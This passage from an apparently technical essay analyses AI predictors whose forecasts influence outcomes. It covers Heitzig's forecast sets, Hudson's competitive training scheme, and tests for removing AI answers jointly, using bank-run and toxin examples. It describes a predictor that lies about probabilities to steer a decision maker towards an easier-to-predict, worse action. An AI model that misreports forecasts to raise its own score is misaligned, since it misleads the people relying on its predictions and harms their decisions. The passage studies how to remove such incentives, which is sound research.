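Heitzig's example is a startup whose investors read the forecast. The startup's chance of success is 0.4 with no forecast, and the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered points up to 0.4, so it leaves out both optimistic forecasts. Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every self-consistent forecast, which gives 0.10 to 0.90. That range favors neither the pessimistic nor the optimistic forecasts, but it is too wide to help the founder much.

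Heitzig's method still depends on what "no answer" means when there are many instances. If a hundred instances all report the same set, no answer means that all of them are silent, and the interval is 0.05 to 0.5. If one instance reports a set while the other 99 release 0.459, the interval is 0.459 to 0.463. This second interval looks precise only because the calculation holds nearly all of the system's influence fixed. The method therefore needs joint removal to find its starting point.

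**Competing predictors.** Hudson's method changes what predictors gain from their forecasts. Predictors forecast the outcome of each possible action, and a decision maker takes the action with the best forecast. A lone predictor scored on accuracy may have a reason to lie. In one example, the first action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The second action's outcome is easier to predict, so the predictor can expect a better logarithmic score if it falsely gives the first action a probability of 0.2. The decision maker then takes the second action, which is worse.

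Hudson instead uses at least two predictors and rewards each with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If an outcome is easier to predict, two honest predictors' scores rise equally and the difference stays at zero, so neither gains by steering the decision towards it. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium (a situation where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts). The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

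Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained only for accuracy, in a setting where their forecasts could affect the decision, became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took but less accurate about the actions as a whole. The decision maker's results also stopped improving. Models trained in competition improved on all three measures. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer decisions. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the steering faster and further than training in which forecasts could not affect the decision.

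The competitors in these experiments came from the same model, so the method can work for instances that share their weights. They also can't gain as a group by cooperating, because their scores always add up to zero. But a predictor that expects an exact copy of itself to match its forecast would expect a score of zero whatever it predicts, so it would have no incentive to be honest.

A Scientist AI couldn't use this training method without giving up one of its own safeguards. Hudson's scores depend on outcomes the forecasts help bring about, but consequence-invariant training must not reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The method also needs a decision maker who can list the options, so it suits a hospital better than a crowd of depositors. It removes only the incentive to steer, so an honest forecast can still start a bank run.

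### Testing whether joint removal is necessary

Removing the other answers makes the supposed world less realistic, so there is no reason to do it if they make no difference. To find out whether they do, one can compare the effect of withholding one answer with the effect of withholding all of them. Bengio and colleagues define risk measures for a single release and for a whole version, but don't use them for this comparison.

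When there is only one forecast, withholding it has the same effect as withholding all of them, so removing a single instance is enough. When a hundred instances each release a forecast of 0.459, withholding one forecast lowers the chance of a run by 0.004, while withholding all of them lowers it by 0.413. The newspaper case therefore requires removing all the instances together.

This comparison can mislead if it starts only from the case where the system has released everything. The examples with two answers about a toxin show why. The numbers are changes in the log-odds of harm.

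| | Withholding one answer after releasing both | Releasing one answer after withholding both | Releasing both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer is enough | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Both answers are necessary | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Only the answer being tested matters | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If both answers are necessary for the harm, withholding one prevents as much harm as withholding both, which suggests that single removal is enough. But each answer appears harmless when released alone. Single removal is safe only if all three numbers are about the same.

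The comparison can also show how many forecasters' answers to remove. Suppose every forecaster releases 0.4 and depositors divide their attention as shown in the table. Each row removes one more group.

| Group removed | Share of attention | Chance of a run after removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.410 |
| The newspaper's forecast | 10% | 0.374 |
| The same version's other answers | 60% | 0.158 |
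| An older version's answers | 10% | 0.122 |
| Rival companies' forecasts | 15% | 0.068 |
| Analysts' guesses about the AI forecasts | 5% | 0.050 |

If the company removed only its own two versions, the answer would still be more than twice what it would be without any AI influence.

Working outward like this can fail if we stop once removing another group changes nothing. In the threshold example with ten instances, nothing changes until the sixth forecast is gone, so we would stop too early. It is safer to start with every forecast removed and put them back for as long as the answer stays the same. Here, four forecasts can return without any effect, and the fifth starts the panic.
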